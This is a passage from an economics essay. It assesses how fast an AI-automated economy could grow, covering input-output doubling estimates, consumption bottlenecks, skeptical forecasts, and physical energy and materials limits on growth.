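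*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) uses a method that depends less on growth theory. Official statistics record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. From these, Binder calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work, with no other improvement in technology. The system would double in about a year if it reinvested all its output, or in about two years after allowing for consumption. Binder cites similar results from other researchers, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025).

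He then tested how much depletion would slow such an economy by assuming that mines and wells needed more equipment for the same output.

| Equipment needed in mining, oil and gas | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| As today | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much | 1.0 years |
| 5 times as much | 1.4 years |
| 10 times as much | 2.2 years |
| 20 times as much | 4.2 years |

Most of the slowdown comes from oil and gas. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need only two to three times as much equipment during the first several doublings. Oil is harder to sustain because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. These estimates ignore every obstacle except physical production, so they are upper limits on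 growth with today's methods, not forecasts. Still, they make it hard to argue that poorer ore alone would hold a fully automated economy to ordinary growth rates.

### Bottlenecks

An economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly if people spend most of their money on what remains scarce. If output of automated goods grows by 30% a year but these goods make up only 10% of spending, and nothing else grows, real GDP grows by 3%.

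In August 2026, Trammell put the chance of a permanent bottleneck of this kind at around 1 in 3. More exactly, he thinks that a good in fixed supply might permanently hold GDP back before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His examples are:

- natural resources for use in production
- natural resources that people enjoy directly, such as beaches
- historical artifacts
- fast transport routes, such as restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths
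- some aspects of governance
- the human touch.

The odds are a personal judgement, but the list is useful because so little of it concerns running out of materials. Trammell points out that only natural resources for production and some aspects of governance are unavoidable bottlenecks. A government could remove the others from GDP by banning paid work and the renting of beaches and artifacts, and measured growth would then accelerate even though people would be worse off.

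The demand for human involvement may become the largest of these limits. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things they value because a particular person provided them. Imas compares this to the shift that moved 40% of American workers off farms. Such spending could hold down GDP growth even if ore were unlimited, because the number of people would still be limited.

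Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out growth above 10% a year, and expect AI's abilities to keep improving rapidly. Even so, they think such growth extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10–15 years, and consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require all of these conditions:

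- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, human services or scarce physical inputs.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Scarce physical inputs are thus only one part of one condition. Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast incomes will grow. Doubling incomes in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6%. Growth of 30% a year would make people about 51 times as rich over the same period. Most people who predict 30% growth have probably not pictured that, which is a reason to discount some of the predictions but not evidence that such growth is impossible. Moll and Imas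 have also bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Trammell describes an economy after full automation, and thinks regulation and slow adoption could plausibly hold growth back for two or three decades before that. Moll and Imas make no claims about 2080 or 2100. Growth could be 4–5% over the next 15 years and become much faster later.

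### Physical ceilings within decades

Very fast growth makes the finite-world argument much stronger in one respect. In Trammell's model of robots building robots, output grows because there are more robots. Twice as many robots of the same kind need twice as much metal and energy, so the value produced per unit of material and energy used does not rise.

Wim Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, complains that growth theory has never dealt properly with energy. This is a fair criticism, especially of models like this one. Naudé's own argument that endless growth is impossible is weaker. He writes that growth of about 2% a year would take world GDP to $500 trillion by 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion by 2046, but those figures come from a model in which the growth rate keeps rising. At a constant 2%, world GDP would be only about $200 trillion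 in 2046. He also repeats Murphy's calculation about waste heat, which assumes that energy use keeps growing.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon faster growth in energy use would reach such limits. The time to any fixed limit is

years = ln(limit/current use)/r,

where r is the continuous growth rate, which is 0.262 for growth of 30% a year. For all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the top of the fraction is 9.1, so the limit is about 35 years away at 30% growth. The table extends this to other limits, using Binder's estimate of solar power and Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat. It assumes that energy use grows as fast as output.

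| Limit on energy use | Years at 4.5% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if output doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 132 | 22 | 8 |
| 6°C of warming from waste heat | 142 | 24 | 9 |
| Moist greenhouse | 189 | 32 | 12 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 207 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's total output | 695 | 117 | 44 |

(The two rows on waste heat assume energy from fusion or fossil fuels.)

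Limits that are centuries away at ordinary growth rates would thus be reached within a working lifetime. Vast stocks of fuel make little difference. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the deuterium in the oceans, which could fuel fusion reactors, would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but about 147 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. At the octopus's rate of increase, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about nine months. Trammell reports that Davidson and Hadshar think robots could probably approach that rate before running short of natural resources. They could do so only briefly, or while they were still a tiny part of the economy.

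Nachtrieb and Smith's headline figure is less convincing. They calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent pace for AI's power demand, the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in 67 years. This calculation applies AI's growth rate to all energy use from the start, although AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity is roughly a fifth of the energy people use, so AI would need about 40 years at that rate to match today's total energy use. In their fuller simulation, which lets AI and other demand grow at different rates, solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100.

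Materials for solar panels might run short before sunlight does. Binder estimates that covering all land with lightweight panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, or 333 times current energy use. Building panels of his design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts and of tin at about 1,000, while copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land. Manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater and probably design panels without caesium. As with other minerals, these shortages would more likely force changes in design than stop solar power from expanding.

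A rising v would delay the limits, but not by much at past rates. If v rose by 1.1% a year, as it has for energy, an economy growing by 30% a year would reach the limit on sunlight in about 36 years instead of 35. If v rose by 10% a year, it would take about 55 years. To keep energy use flat, v would have to rise by 30% a year.

Growth this fast could therefore last only a few decades on Earth, though people could become enormously rich in that time. If v stayed the same, output would be 333 times today's level when panels covered all the land. After that, growth on Earth would have to come from increases in v, and so from ideas.

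AI could also speed up the search for ideas. Trammell suggests that machines working 100 times as fast as people might make the next thousand years' discoveries in ten years. If v has a ceiling, such an economy might come close to it within a lifetime. If it has none, the limit on energy would still restrict the number of AI researchers. The economist Pascual Restrepo argues that output cannot grow indefinitely unless the inputs to every essential task also grow or become infinitely valuable, and AI research needs chips and electricity. Researchers could get more from each chip for a while, but Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that progress in software, chip design and chip production will eventually level off.

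The model would then return to the case in its third row, with a constant number of researchers, but at a far higher level. If research effort rose to a million times today's level and stayed there, productivity would rise about 140-fold in the first century but only about 25% in the second.
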